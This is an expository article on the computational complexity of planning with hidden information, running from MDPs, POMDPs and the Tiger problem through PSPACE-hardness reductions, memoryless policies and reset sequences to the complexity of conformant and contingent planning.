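# The computational complexity of planning with hidden information

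## What does planning with hidden information involve, and what counts as hard?

Planning is choosing actions in advance to reach a goal or earn a high reward. It is a central subject of artificial intelligence and of operations research, the mathematics of logistics and management. A planner, whether a person or a program, works from a model of the possible situations, the available actions and the effects of each action. In many tasks, the planner cannot see which situation holds. A doctor has to infer a disease from its symptoms, and a Battleship player fires at ships that only the opponent can see. Computational complexity theory measures how fast the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. Since the 1980s, researchers have used it to work out how much harder planning becomes when information is hidden.

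Military writers use the term "fog of war" for a commander's uncertainty about the enemy, the ground and his own forces. The theorems and experiments that follow concern how far any planner, however intelligent, could overcome such uncertainty by computation alone.

### From a visible world to a hidden one

The simplest model is classical planning, as in a sliding-tile puzzle. Nothing is hidden, the planner knows the starting state (a full description of the situation at one moment), and every action has one predictable effect. The planner can therefore calculate every later state in advance, so a plan is just a list of actions, and looking at the puzzle along the way would add no information.

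In a Markov decision process (MDP), actions have random effects, but the agent always knows the current state. For example, a robot's wheels may sometimes slip, but the robot always knows where it is. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

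Such a robot needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every history of actions and observations, because a fixed list of actions works poorly when nobody can predict where a slip will leave the robot. In an MDP, the rule can be based on just the current state and the number of steps remaining, as in "at the junction by the lift, turn left". The horizon is the number of steps that count towards the plan's score, so a robot with battery for fifty moves has a horizon of fifty. When the task has no natural end, planners often use an infinite horizon with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to assuming that the run stops after each step with probability 1 − γ.

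In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the planner cannot see the state and gets only an observation after each action. An observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot that moves through an office building and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner or a T-junction for an L-junction. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) borrows an example from earlier work, in which a parent deciding when to feed a baby has to guess its hunger from fussiness and the time since the last feed. A POMDP does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, so the same framework covers a robot that loses time by stopping to ask the way and one that learns about its location by driving into a dead end.

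A POMDP whose observations carry no information is a blind MDP. The robot's wheels still slip, but its sensors don't work. The robot has nothing to react to, so its policy is a fixed sequence of actions. The ordinary MDP is the opposite extreme, a POMDP with perfect observations.

Another family of models drops the probabilities and requires plans that are certain to succeed. A conformant plan is a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every possible starting state without any sensing. For example, a robot that moves reliably but starts in an unknown cell of a ten-cell corridor can reach the west wall by taking nine steps west, provided that a step into the wall leaves it in place. A contingent plan branches on what the planner observes. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a rover that resets a tripped breaker at an uncrewed Moon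 base and has to find a new power module if the breaker trips again. The spare in the inventory turns out to be unusable, and the good modules are in live units, where pulling one out permanently ruins its connector. A plan for this repair needs to branch before the irreversible step of removing a module.

### Beliefs and the Tiger problem

A planner that can't observe the state directly could react only to its latest observation. The office robot would then do the same thing at every spot that looks the same, which Kaelbling and colleagues call "hardly a promising approach". Acting on the single most probable state is better, but that state alone doesn't show how uncertain the robot is about its position, so the robot can't tell when it is lost enough to ask for directions. The planner therefore has to keep track of a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state.

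A belief can be a set of states or a probability distribution over states. If the plan must reach the goal with certainty, the exact probabilities do not matter, so the belief can be the set of states that remain possible. In *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, Rintanen (2004) stresses that this difference is important because a finite set of states has finitely many subsets but infinitely many probability distributions. In a POMDP, the belief b is a distribution that assigns a probability b(s) to each state s.

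Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′ after action a and observation o:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum on the right uses the old probabilities to predict how likely each state is after the action. Multiplying by O(s′, a, o) then gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely. Dividing by Pr(o | a, b), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

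Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with a problem that is now a standard example in the field. A tiger is behind one of two closed doors and a reward is behind the other. Opening the door with the reward earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The planner may also listen, which subtracts 1 point and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. Opening either door starts a new round, with the tiger behind a door chosen at random.

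Suppose the planner begins with no idea, so that b(left) = 0.5, and hears the tiger on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing, and the rule gives

b′(left) = (0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

If a second report agrees, the calculation starts from 0.85:

b′(left) = (0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.97.

If the second report had pointed to the right, the two would have cancelled and the belief would have gone back to 0.5. The belief depends only on the difference between the number of "left" and "right" reports.

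With one step remaining and belief p that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door earns 10p − 100(1 − p) points on average. This is better than listening, which earns −1, only if p is above 0.9. After one report that the tiger is on the left, p is 0.85 and opening the door loses 6.5 points on average. After two such reports, p is about 0.97 and opening it gains about 6.7.

The best policy also depends on how many steps remain. Kaelbling and colleagues found that with two or three steps left, the planner should listen first whatever its belief, because opening a door moves the tiger and makes everything the planner has learned about its location useless. With four or more steps left, opening a door immediately is best for some beliefs. Over an infinite discounted horizon, the best policy they computed for a planner that starts with no idea where the tiger is was to keep listening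 until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the required difference grows to five.

In the Tiger problem, the hidden state does not change between observations. In a second example from the same paper, it changes as a robot moves. Four cells lie in a row, the third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move east or west goes in the opposite direction one time in ten, and a move into an end wall leaves the robot where it is. A robot that is equally likely to be in cells 1, 2 and 4 moves east and does not see the goal. Its belief then assigns those cells probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities become about 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. After failing to see the goal twice, the robot can infer that it is probably in cell 4, at the east wall.

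These updates show why a POMDP is itself an MDP, with beliefs in place of states. The planner always knows its own belief, because it computes it, even though the state of the world is hidden. The probabilities of the next belief depend only on the current belief and the action. In the Tiger problem, listening at belief 0.5 leads to 0.85 or 0.15, each with probability one half. Listening at 0.85 leads to 0.97 with probability 0.745 (the chance of another "left" report) and back to 0.5 with probability 0.255. These are the MDP's transition probabilities. Its reward for an action is the average of R(s, a) over the states, weighted by the belief. The planner loses nothing by forgetting the history, since two histories that end in the same belief have the same prospects from there on.

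Kaelbling and colleagues themselves raise the objection that this construction seems to reward the planner for merely believing that it is in a good state. They answer that a belief computed from a correct model matches the true probabilities, so the average reward computed from that belief is the true average. This answer requires a correct model, which complexity theorems about planning generally assume. The theorems concern how much computation a planner needs when it already knows the rules of its world.

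Dynamic programming solves an MDP by working backwards. It finds the best action in each state with one step remaining, then uses those answers to find the best action with two steps remaining, and so on. According to Dobson and colleagues, this takes about K⁴ operations when the states, actions and steps each number at most K. A POMDP can be treated as an MDP over beliefs, but this belief MDP has infinitely many states, so dynamic programming can't go through them one by one. Planning on a grid of beliefs gives approximate answers, but a grid fine enough for a good approximation has a number of points exponential in K. Planning over histories has a similar problem, because the number of histories is exponential in the horizon.

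The number of policies grows even faster. A policy for the Tiger problem over four steps must specify one of three actions at the start and after every possible sequence of reports. That is 15 choices, which gives 3¹⁵ or about 14 million policies. Over ten steps there are 1,023 choices and roughly 10⁴⁸⁸ policies. A large number of policies does not by itself make planning hard, since an MDP also has exponentially many and dynamic programming finds the best one without listing them. Showing that no such shortcut exists when states are hidden takes a different kind of argument.

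### Two ways to write a problem down

Complexity theory measures effort against the length of the input, so the measured difficulty of a planning problem depends on how the problem is described. A table encoding lists every state and, for each action, the probability of moving from each state to each other state. A compact encoding lists facts, and each combination of facts is a state. It describes each action by the facts the action requires and the facts it changes.

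A building with ten doors, each locked or unlocked, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. A table encoding the action "unlock door 3" has 1,024 × 1,024 entries, over a million, and nearly all are zero. A compact encoding takes one line: given the key, door 3 becomes unlocked and everything else stays the same. With thirty doors, the compact encoding still takes one line, but the table has more than 10¹⁸ entries. Boutilier and Poole (1996), in *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes*, took this growth as a reason to seek methods that work directly on the compact description.

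Hidden information adds a second exponential because the planner must reason about sets of states. With n facts, there are 2ⁿ states and 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets of states. For ten doors that the planner cannot see, that is 2¹⁰²⁴ sets, about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸.

The same puzzle can therefore count as easy in one encoding and hard in the other, so a theorem that planning is hard means little unless we know which encoding it assumes. Helmert and Röger (2025) explain in *Planning and Optimization B6. Computational Complexity of Planning* that ordinary search finds a classical plan in time polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states is exponential in the number of facts, and the program receives the facts as its input. Similarly, testing a number x for factors by trying every smaller number takes about x divisions, which is exponential in the number of digits of x. If x has sixty binary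 digits, that can be more divisions than there have been seconds since the universe began.

### What "hard" means

Complexity theorists mostly study decision problems, which are questions with a yes or no answer. For planning with a required goal, the question is whether a plan exists. For a POMDP, it is whether some policy scores at least c on average. This restriction matters little, because knowing the best achievable score answers the question for every c, and a method that answers it for every c can be used to approximate the best score as closely as needed by binary search.

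A reduction quickly (in polynomial time) translates any input of one problem into an input of another with the same answer. The lecture notes *Conditional planning* contain one that also shows what hidden information does, slightly simplified here. It starts from satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some setting of the yes/no variables x₁ to xₙ makes a logical formula φ true. In the classical planning version, the variables are facts that all start false, each has an action that makes it true, and the goal is for φ to hold. A plan exists exactly when some setting makes φ true, so a fast program for compactly encoded planning would also solve SAT quickly.

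Now let φ also contain variables y₁ to yₘ, which no action changes and the planner cannot see. A conformant plan has to work for every possible state, so one exists exactly when some setting of the x's makes φ true for all settings of the y's. Checking a proposed plan by trying every setting of the y's takes 2ᵐ evaluations of φ, compared with one when there were no hidden variables.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, which makes it at least as difficult as any of them. It is complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. One can prove that a planning problem is hard by reducing a problem already known to be hard to it, or by showing that it can simulate, step by step, any computation the class allows.

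Each class is defined by a bound on time or memory. The figures in the table below use n², 2ⁿ and 2^(2ⁿ) as typical polynomial, exponential and doubly exponential bounds, where n is the length of the input.

| Class | What suffices to solve its problems | Typical bound at n = 10 | Typical bound at n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | polynomial time | 100 steps | 400 steps |
| NP | polynomial time to check a proposed solution | 100 steps per check | 400 steps per check |
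| PSPACE | polynomial memory | 100 cells | 400 cells |
| EXP | exponential time | 1,024 steps | 1,048,576 steps |
| EXPSPACE | exponential memory | 1,024 cells | 1,048,576 cells |
| 2-EXP | doubly exponential time | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ steps | a number of steps with 315,653 digits |

Deciding whether two whole numbers share a factor is in P. SAT is in NP because a proposed setting of the variables is quick to check, but nobody has found a polynomial-time method for solving it. Classical planning in the compact encoding is PSPACE-complete, a result Rintanen credits to Bylander in 1994. Deciding whether White can force a win in chess on an n-by-n board is in EXP.

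Each class contains the ones above it in the table. A program that runs for n² steps can use at most n² memory cells, so P lies inside PSPACE. NP does too, because a program with little memory can test every proposed solution by reusing the same cells for each test. PSPACE lies inside EXP because a computer with m two-valued cells has on the order of 2ᵐ possible configurations, and if it ever returns to an earlier one, it will loop forever. Any program that finishes must therefore do so within exponential time. The same two arguments, one exponential higher, show that EXP lies inside EXPSPACE and EXPSPACE inside 2-EXP. Some of these classes may be equal, since mathematicians have proved only some of them to be different.

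Quasi-polynomial time, about K to the power log K for an input of size K, lies between polynomial and exponential time. At K = 1,024, with logarithms to base 2, that is 2¹⁰⁰ or about 10³⁰ steps. This is far more than polynomial-time algorithms take in practice, but far fewer than the roughly 10³⁰⁸ steps of an algorithm that takes 2 to the power K.

Undecidable problems lie outside all of these classes, because no program can solve them correctly on every input, however much time and memory it has. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) contains a version of Alan Turing's 1936 proof that this problem is undecidable. If a program could decide halting, we could use it to build a program D that halts on exactly those programs that run forever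 when given their own text as input. Given its own text, D would then halt if and only if it ran forever, which is a contradiction. So D cannot exist, and neither can a program that decides halting.

Undecidability is a property of a whole family of inputs, and individual inputs may still be solved. The encyclopedia's example is a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and halts if it finds one. Nobody could say whether the program would halt until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem, which showed that it never does.

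Hardness results for the lower classes also need careful reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* defines a program's running time at size n as the maximum over all inputs of that size, and a problem's class depends on how this worst case grows as n increases. A problem can therefore be hard even if most of its inputs are easy. Dobson and colleagues note that many problems that are NP-hard in the worst case can be solved efficiently in practice, because real problems tend to have more structure than the worst ones. Hardness also concerns inputs of unlimited size. Chess on the ordinary board of 64 squares is a single finite problem, so a theorem about n by n boards puts no lower limit on the work of solving it.

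## Why is planning to a deadline PSPACE-hard when the state is hidden?

A deadline leaves a planner with finitely many policies worth comparing, so a program could in principle try them all and keep the best. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that finding the best policy is P-complete when the state is visible and PSPACE-complete when it is hidden.

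### What the theorem covers

Given a POMDP, a horizon and a target c, the problem is to decide whether some policy earns at least c on average within the horizon. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) describes the encoding that researchers still use, a table in which each number is a fraction of two binary integers. The horizon is in unary, so fifty steps take fifty marks instead of two digits.

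Because the horizon is written in unary, the number of steps before the deadline can't exceed the length of the input. In binary, a deadline of a trillion steps would take only 40 digits, and just carrying out the plan would take time exponential in the number of digits. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) say in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* that they know of no result that settles the complexity for binary horizons.

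The problem is PSPACE-hard even in a restricted form. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) restates this result for the case where no cost is negative and the horizon is at most the number of states. The question is whether some policy has an expected total cost of exactly 0. Since costs cannot cancel out, such a policy must have zero probability of taking an action in a state where that action has a positive cost. A policy fails whether the probability of a costly event is one half or one in a million. The problem is therefore hard even when the planner only wants a guarantee of safety, so the hardness does not come from the arithmetic of probabilities.

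When the state is visible, dynamic programming needs about |S|²|A| operations per step for |S| states and |A| actions, according to the survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011). The policy it produces is a table with one entry for each state and step. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, that is a billion operations and a table of 100,000 entries. This planning problem is P-complete, which suggests that using many processors would not speed it up greatly.

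### Formulas with "for all"

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved hardness by a reduction from quantified Boolean formulas. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of the variables makes a formula true. A quantified formula puts "there exists" (∃) or "for all" (∀) in front of each variable, in a fixed order. *Hive is PSPACE-Hard* (2025), a paper about a board game, gives the usual definition of when such a formula is true. A formula that begins with ∃x is true if the rest is true for at least one value of x, and one that begins with ∀x is true if the rest is true for both values. After the last quantifier comes a list of clauses that must all hold, such as (x or y) and (not x or not y).

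These two clauses together require x and y to differ. The formula is true with the quantifiers ∀y ∃x, because x can always take the opposite value to y, but false with ∃x ∀y, because no single value of x differs from both values of y. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) describes such a formula as a game in which one player sets the "there exists" variables and an opponent sets the "for all" variables. The formula is true exactly when the first player has a winning strategy.

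Deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true is PSPACE-complete. Polynomial memory is enough because a program can try one value of each variable, then reuse the same memory to try the other. The problem is PSPACE-hard because a short formula can describe a very long computation. A machine can get from configuration A to configuration B in 2ᵏ steps if it can get from A to some midpoint M in 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps and from M to B in another 2ᵏ⁻¹. "For all" lets one copy of the shorter formula cover both halves, so doubling the running time adds only one layer of polynomial size. Since a machine with m memory cells can run for only about 2ᵐ steps without repeating a configuration, about m layers are enough.

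### The hidden clause

The reduction turns a formula with m clauses and n variables into a POMDP. The first step picks one of the m clauses uniformly at random, and the planner does not see which. The variables then come up one at a time in the order of the quantifiers. The planner chooses the value of each "there exists" variable, while a fair coin sets each "for all" variable and the planner sees the result. After the last variable, the planner receives a penalty of 1 if the hidden clause is false and 0 if it is true. The question is whether some policy has an expected penalty of 0.

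The state needs to record only the hidden clause, the next variable, the value of the last variable, and whether any value so far has made the hidden clause true. The planner observes the next variable and the last value. A formula with m clauses and n variables becomes a POMDP with about 4mn states, so 100 clauses and 50 variables give about 20,000 states, although the variables have 2⁵⁰ possible settings.

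If the formula is true, the planner can copy the winning strategy from the game. Every clause, including the hidden one, then ends up true whatever the coins show, so the penalty is 0. If the formula is false, then for every policy, some sequence of coin flips leaves at least one clause false. The policy cannot depend on the hidden clause, so this sequence produces the same setting of the variables whichever clause is hidden. With r coin flips, the sequence has probability 1/2ʳ, and the hidden clause is false with probability at least 1/m, so the expected penalty is at least 1/(m × 2ʳ). Coin flips can replace the opponent because a policy has an expected penalty of 0 only if it avoids the penalty for every possible sequence of flips.

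The reduction keeps the table small by having the state track only one clause, which is hidden from the planner. If the state recorded which of the m clauses were already true, it would need up to 2ᵐ versions. Because the planner doesn't know which clause is tracked, it has to make all of them true. Its belief amounts to a list of the clauses that are true so far. There can be up to 2ᵐ such lists, and dynamic programming over beliefs may have to handle all of them.

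The coins also matter. Bovy and colleagues note that the problem is in NP if the starting state is hidden but every later transition and observation is deterministic. Each starting state then leads to a single history under a given policy, so the policy needs instructions for no more complete histories than there are states. With coins, the number of histories can double at every "for all" variable.

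### The two-clause example

Suppose the hidden clause is either (x or y) or (not x or not y), each with probability one half. The table gives the penalty for each of four ways of choosing x in the four equally likely cases.

| Hidden clause | y | x always true | x always false | x opposite to y | x chosen to fit the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x or y | true | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x or y | false | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
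| not x or not y | true | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not x or not y | false | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

A planner that has to set x before the coin sets y can set x to true, to false, or at random, and its expected penalty is 1/4 in each case. This equals the lower bound 1/(m × 2ʳ) for m = 2 clauses and r = 1 coin flip. If the planner sees y first, it can always avoid the penalty by giving x the opposite value. If it sees the clause instead, it can always avoid the penalty by setting x to true for (x or y) and to false for the other clause.

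In this example, seeing y early helps the planner as much as seeing the clause, but only seeing the clause makes large problems of this kind easy. A planner that sees the clause has an MDP and needs to make only that clause true. If it instead sees some coins early, it still has to satisfy every clause at once, and formulas with many alternating quantifiers remain as hard as before.

Bovy and colleagues reused the hidden clause in a problem where the sensor gives every state its own label, but the planner does not know which of several labellings applies. Each labelling shifts the labels from one clause to another, so a label does not reveal the clause. Finding the policy that does best under the worst labelling is again PSPACE-hard, even though each labelling on its own gives an ordinary MDP.

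### Why polynomial memory is enough

To show that the problem is PSPACE-complete, we also have to solve it in polynomial memory. Writing out whole policies and comparing them would take too much memory, since a single policy can be exponentially long. Brice and colleagues describe a program that instead builds a policy one action at a time, following each history to its end before starting on the next. When it finishes the part of the policy that follows a given history, it computes that part's expected reward, keeps the number and erases the part.

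For a single POMDP, a recursive formula does the same job. Let V(b, h) be the best expected reward from belief b with h steps left, and let V(b, 0) = 0. Then

V(b, h) = maxₐ [ R(b, a) + Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) × V(b′, h − 1) ]

where R(b, a) is the average reward of action a under belief b, and b′ is the updated belief. The program goes through the actions and observations one after another and reuses the same memory for each. At any moment, it stores one belief, one action and a running total for each level of the recursion, and there are only as many levels as steps. Brice and colleagues also prove that polynomially many bits can hold each expected reward exactly.

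Their program guesses each action, and the proof assumes that it guesses correctly whenever a correct guess exists. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) justifies this with Savitch's theorem, which shows that an ordinary program can do the same computation without guessing, with only a polynomial increase in memory. The formula above doesn't need guesses because it takes the maximum over all actions.

The recursion saves memory but takes a long time. For ten steps of the Tiger problem, with three actions and two possible reports, it goes through about 30 million sequences of actions and reports. This is far fewer than the 10⁴⁸⁸ policies, because the recursion picks the best action separately after each history. For 100 steps, it goes through about 3 × 10⁷⁷ sequences, while the number of levels to store grows only from 10 to 100. In the Tiger problem, a program can avoid most of this work by merging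 histories that end in the same belief. A method that solved every POMDP in polynomial time could be used to solve every problem in PSPACE, including every problem in NP, in polynomial time.

Brice and colleagues tested these ideas on problems in which the planner must also allow for several possible starting states. They describe their polynomial-memory program as too slow for most inputs. Within the one-hour limit, a faster program that can use exponential memory solved problems with up to 574 reachable states, but none with a horizon above seven steps. The horizon affected the running time more than the number of states did.

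### Planners that ignore part of the history

A planner can make the search easier by limiting what its policy may depend on, but this usually lowers the reward. In *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997) classified many combinations of policy type and encoding, and found problems that are complete for complexity classes ranging from logarithmic to exponential memory. The table below assumes a table encoding and a horizon written in unary.

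| What the policy may depend on | Difficulty of finding the best policy |
|---|---|
| the true state and the step number | P-complete |
| the full history | PSPACE-complete |
| the step number only (blind MDP) | NP-complete |
| the latest observation, with or without the step number | NP-complete |
| observations and a small, fixed number of memory states | NP-complete |
| the full history, read by a short program | NP^PP-complete |

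In a blind MDP, the plan is a list of actions. A program can check a proposed list by updating the probability of each state once per step, so the problem is in NP. In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk prove hardness with a reduction from SAT that keeps the hidden clause and drops the coins. The planner sets all the variables itself and reaches the goal if its setting makes the hidden clause true. A list of actions that always succeeds therefore gives a setting that makes the whole formula true. If no such setting exists, every list fails for at least one of the m clauses and succeeds with probability at most 1 − 1/m.

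A planner without sensors has fewer kinds of plan to consider, so its best plan is easier to compute but may be worse. Littman and colleagues give the example of a sand castle. Each attempt to dig a moat works half the time, and building the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 behind a moat and 1/4 without one. The fixed plan "dig, dig, build" succeeds with probability 0.4375. A planner that can see whether there is a moat can dig until there is one, up to three times, and then build. This plan succeeds with probability 0.46875 and uses fewer actions on average.

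A memoryless policy depends only on the latest observation. Lusena and colleagues show that finding the best one is NP-complete, using a different reduction from SAT that needs neither chance nor a hidden clause. The process goes through the formula clause by clause. At each step, the planner sees only the name of a variable and chooses its value. If that value makes the clause true, the process moves to the next clause, and otherwise it moves to the next variable in the same clause. The planner earns a reward of 1 if every clause is true. Without memory or a clock, it has to choose the same value every time it sees the same variable.

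With the clauses (x or y) and (not x or not y), a policy that answers "true" for x and "false" for y passes the first clause at x and the second at y. A planner with memory could answer "true" for x in one clause and "false" in the next, and earn the reward even when no single setting of the variables satisfies every clause. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) develops a faster method for finding good memoryless policies and notes that the complexity of the exact solution grows exponentially with the horizon.

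Choosing actions at random can help a planner without memory, since a robot that always turns the same way at identical-looking junctions may go round in circles. But it can also make the best plan harder to find. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, studied a planner with no sensors, memory or clock that collects discounted rewards forever. If the planner has to repeat one action, a program can find the best one by trying each in turn. If it may choose actions at random, with the same probabilities at every step, finding the best probabilities is NP-hard.

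In the reduction by Vlassis and colleagues, the actions are the points of a network, and the planner incurs a penalty whenever two successive actions are the same point or two linked points. The planner can minimize the expected penalty by choosing uniformly at random from a largest set of points with no links between them. If that set has k points, the chance of a penalty at each step after the first is 1/k, so finding the lowest expected penalty reveals the size of the set, which is a well-known NP-hard problem. Vlassis and colleagues also show that the planning problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots is at most a given integer. Nobody has shown that this problem is in NP, so the planning problem may lie outside NP too.

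A policy can sometimes be optimal with only a little memory. Lusena and colleagues mention a maze for which one bit is enough. If the number of memory states is small, a program can treat each pair of a world state and a memory state as a single state and then look for a memoryless policy, so the problem stays in NP. Littman and colleagues found that looking for a small plan is NP-complete even when the state is visible, because the plan may be too small to hold a separate instruction for every state. The size limit therefore makes planning harder when the state is visible and easier when it is hidden. Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk (1997) observe in *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* that once the planner is limited to small plans of this kind, it matters very little whether the state is visible.

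A policy written as a short program can use the whole history without listing a response to every possible history. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (2000) shows that even computing the expected reward of such a policy is complete for the class PP. A typical problem in PP is to decide whether more than half of all settings of the variables make a formula true, which depends on a count over exponentially many settings. The expected reward depends on a similar sum over histories. If a policy has few memory states, it treats many histories alike, and an algorithm can add up their rewards in groups, but a policy that reads the full history may respond differently to each one.

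Finding the best short program is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems solvable by guessing an answer and checking it with a PP computation. This class contains NP and PP and lies inside PSPACE. Littman and colleagues found the same two classes, PP and NP^PP, for fixed sequences of actions when the encoding is compact.

### The size of an optimal policy

Lusena and colleagues calculate that a policy that lists an action for every history needs c + c² + … + cᴴ entries, where c is the number of possible observations and H is the number of steps in the horizon. With two observations and 50 steps, that is about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ entries. No polynomial-time program could print such a list, even if computing the entries took no time.

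A long list can still have a short description. In the Tiger problem with no deadline, the rule "listen until one side is two reports ahead" covers every possible history. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis asked whether an optimal policy always has an efficient form like this. They concluded that, even with unlimited time to prepare, a planner limited to polynomial memory and time once the task begins most likely cannot act optimally in general.

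In the hidden-clause problem, a short, fast program probably can't always avoid all penalties, even when some policy can. If it could, a quantified formula would be true exactly when there exists a short, fast program such that, for all coin results and all clauses, the penalty is 0. That condition has one "there exists" followed by one "for all", so every quantified formula, however often its quantifiers alternate, would reduce to one that alternates only once. Complexity theorists consider this very unlikely, although nobody has ruled it out.

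Long preparation does not remove the difficulty, because its results must fit in the memory the planner has when it acts. A planner with enough time between moves can avoid storing a policy by rerunning the recursion from its current belief to compute only the next action, but each such computation takes exponential time in the worst case.

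## How much harder is planning with no sensors or with partial sensors?

When a plan must succeed with certainty, the planner's belief is just the set of states that remain possible. The planner can shrink this set even without sensors, because an action may lead from two states to the same one.

### Resetting a machine without seeing it

Suppose a machine has four states, numbered 0 to 3, and two buttons. Button b moves the machine to the next state, and from 3 back to 0. Button a moves it from 0 to 1 and has no effect in the other states. A planner that cannot see the machine and does not know where it started can still bring it to state 1 by pressing abbbabbba.

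| Press | Button | States still possible |
|---|---|---|
| start | | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 1 | a | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | b | 0, 2, 3 |
| 3 | b | 0, 1, 3 |
| 4 | b | 0, 1, 2 |
| 5 | a | 1, 2 |
| 6 | b | 2, 3 |
| 7 | b | 0, 3 |
| 8 | b | 0, 1 |
| 9 | a | 1 |

Button b never shrinks the set of possible states, and button a shrinks it only when 0 and 1 are both possible. Both are already possible after the third press, but pressing a then leaves states 1 and 3, which are as far apart as two states can be. The planner would need six more presses, for ten in all. So a planner that always shrinks the set as soon as it can does not find the shortest plan.

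The machine is from a series by Jan Černý that has one machine for each number of states n. *List of Results on the Černý Conjecture and Reset Thresholds* (Volkov, 2025) reports Černý's proof that the shortest reset sequence for these machines has (n − 1)² presses. The Černý conjecture, which dates from the 1960s, is that no resettable machine with n states needs more. A classic upper bound is (n³ − n)/6. For 100 states, the conjectured maximum is 9,801 presses, while the classic bound is 166,650. Later work has lowered the leading coefficient, that of n³, only from about 0.1667 to 0.1654.

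The conjecture is still open. *Synchronizing Automata* (Szykuła, August 2026) lists it as unsolved, and *Shortest Synchronizing Words on Product Automata* (November 2026) also treats it as unproved. In *The Černý Conjecture for One-Cluster Automata via Annular Spectral Descent* (2026), Zhu, working with OpenAI's Codex, proved it for machines with a button that, pressed repeatedly, leads from every state into the same cycle.

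Deciding whether a reset sequence exists is much easier. One exists exactly when the planner can merge every pair of states, since it can then merge one pair after another and the set of possible states never grows. According to Szykuła, a program can check this in time proportional to n². The question becomes PSPACE-complete if the machine is known to start in a given subset of its states, because a sequence that merges one pair may move the others to states that no sequence can merge. The planner then has to reason about whole sets of states, of which there are 2ⁿ.

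These are worst cases. For a two-button machine whose transitions are chosen at random, Szykuła's experiments suggest that the length of the shortest reset sequence grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of states.

### The four theorems

The results so far assume a table encoding, while the next four assume a compact one. Bylander settled the complexity of classical planning in 1994. Littman settled it in 1997 for planning with full observation and uncertain effects, where an action has several possible outcomes with no probabilities attached. Haslum and Jonsson settled it for conformant planning in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, and Rintanen settled it for contingent planning.

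| What is uncertain | What the planner observes | Form of the plan | Difficulty | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | no need to observe | list of actions | PSPACE-complete | Bylander, 1994 |
| effects of actions | the whole state | an action for each state | EXP-complete | Littman, 1997 |
| starting state or effects | nothing | list of actions (conformant) | EXPSPACE-complete | Haslum and Jonsson, 1999 |
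| starting state and effects | some of the facts | branching (contingent) | 2-EXP-complete | Rintanen, 2004 |

Two changes account for all four results. Hiding the state makes the planner work with sets of states, which exponentially increases the memory it needs. Letting the plan branch on uncertain outcomes makes planning a kind of game between the planner and the world, which turns a bound on memory into an exponentially larger bound on time.

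### Classical planning and a short tape

In the hardness proofs, a plan simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. The machine's head moves along a tape of cells, each containing one symbol. A fixed list of rules uses the machine's current internal state and the symbol under the head to determine what the head writes, which way it moves and the machine's next state.

Bylander proved that classical planning is PSPACE-hard by turning any Turing machine with polynomially many cells into a planning problem. The facts record the symbol in every cell, the position of the head and the internal state. Each action carries out one of the machine's rules. The goal is for the machine to accept its input, so a plan exists exactly when the machine accepts.

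Polynomial memory is also enough to solve the problem. A plan never has to visit a state twice, so with n facts it needs fewer than 2ⁿ steps. A program can repeatedly halve the plan, as in the proof for quantified formulas, trying every state as the midpoint and storing only one midpoint at a time for each level of halving. With 30 facts, it stores 30 midpoints of 30 bits each, or 900 bits, to search plans of up to a billion steps.

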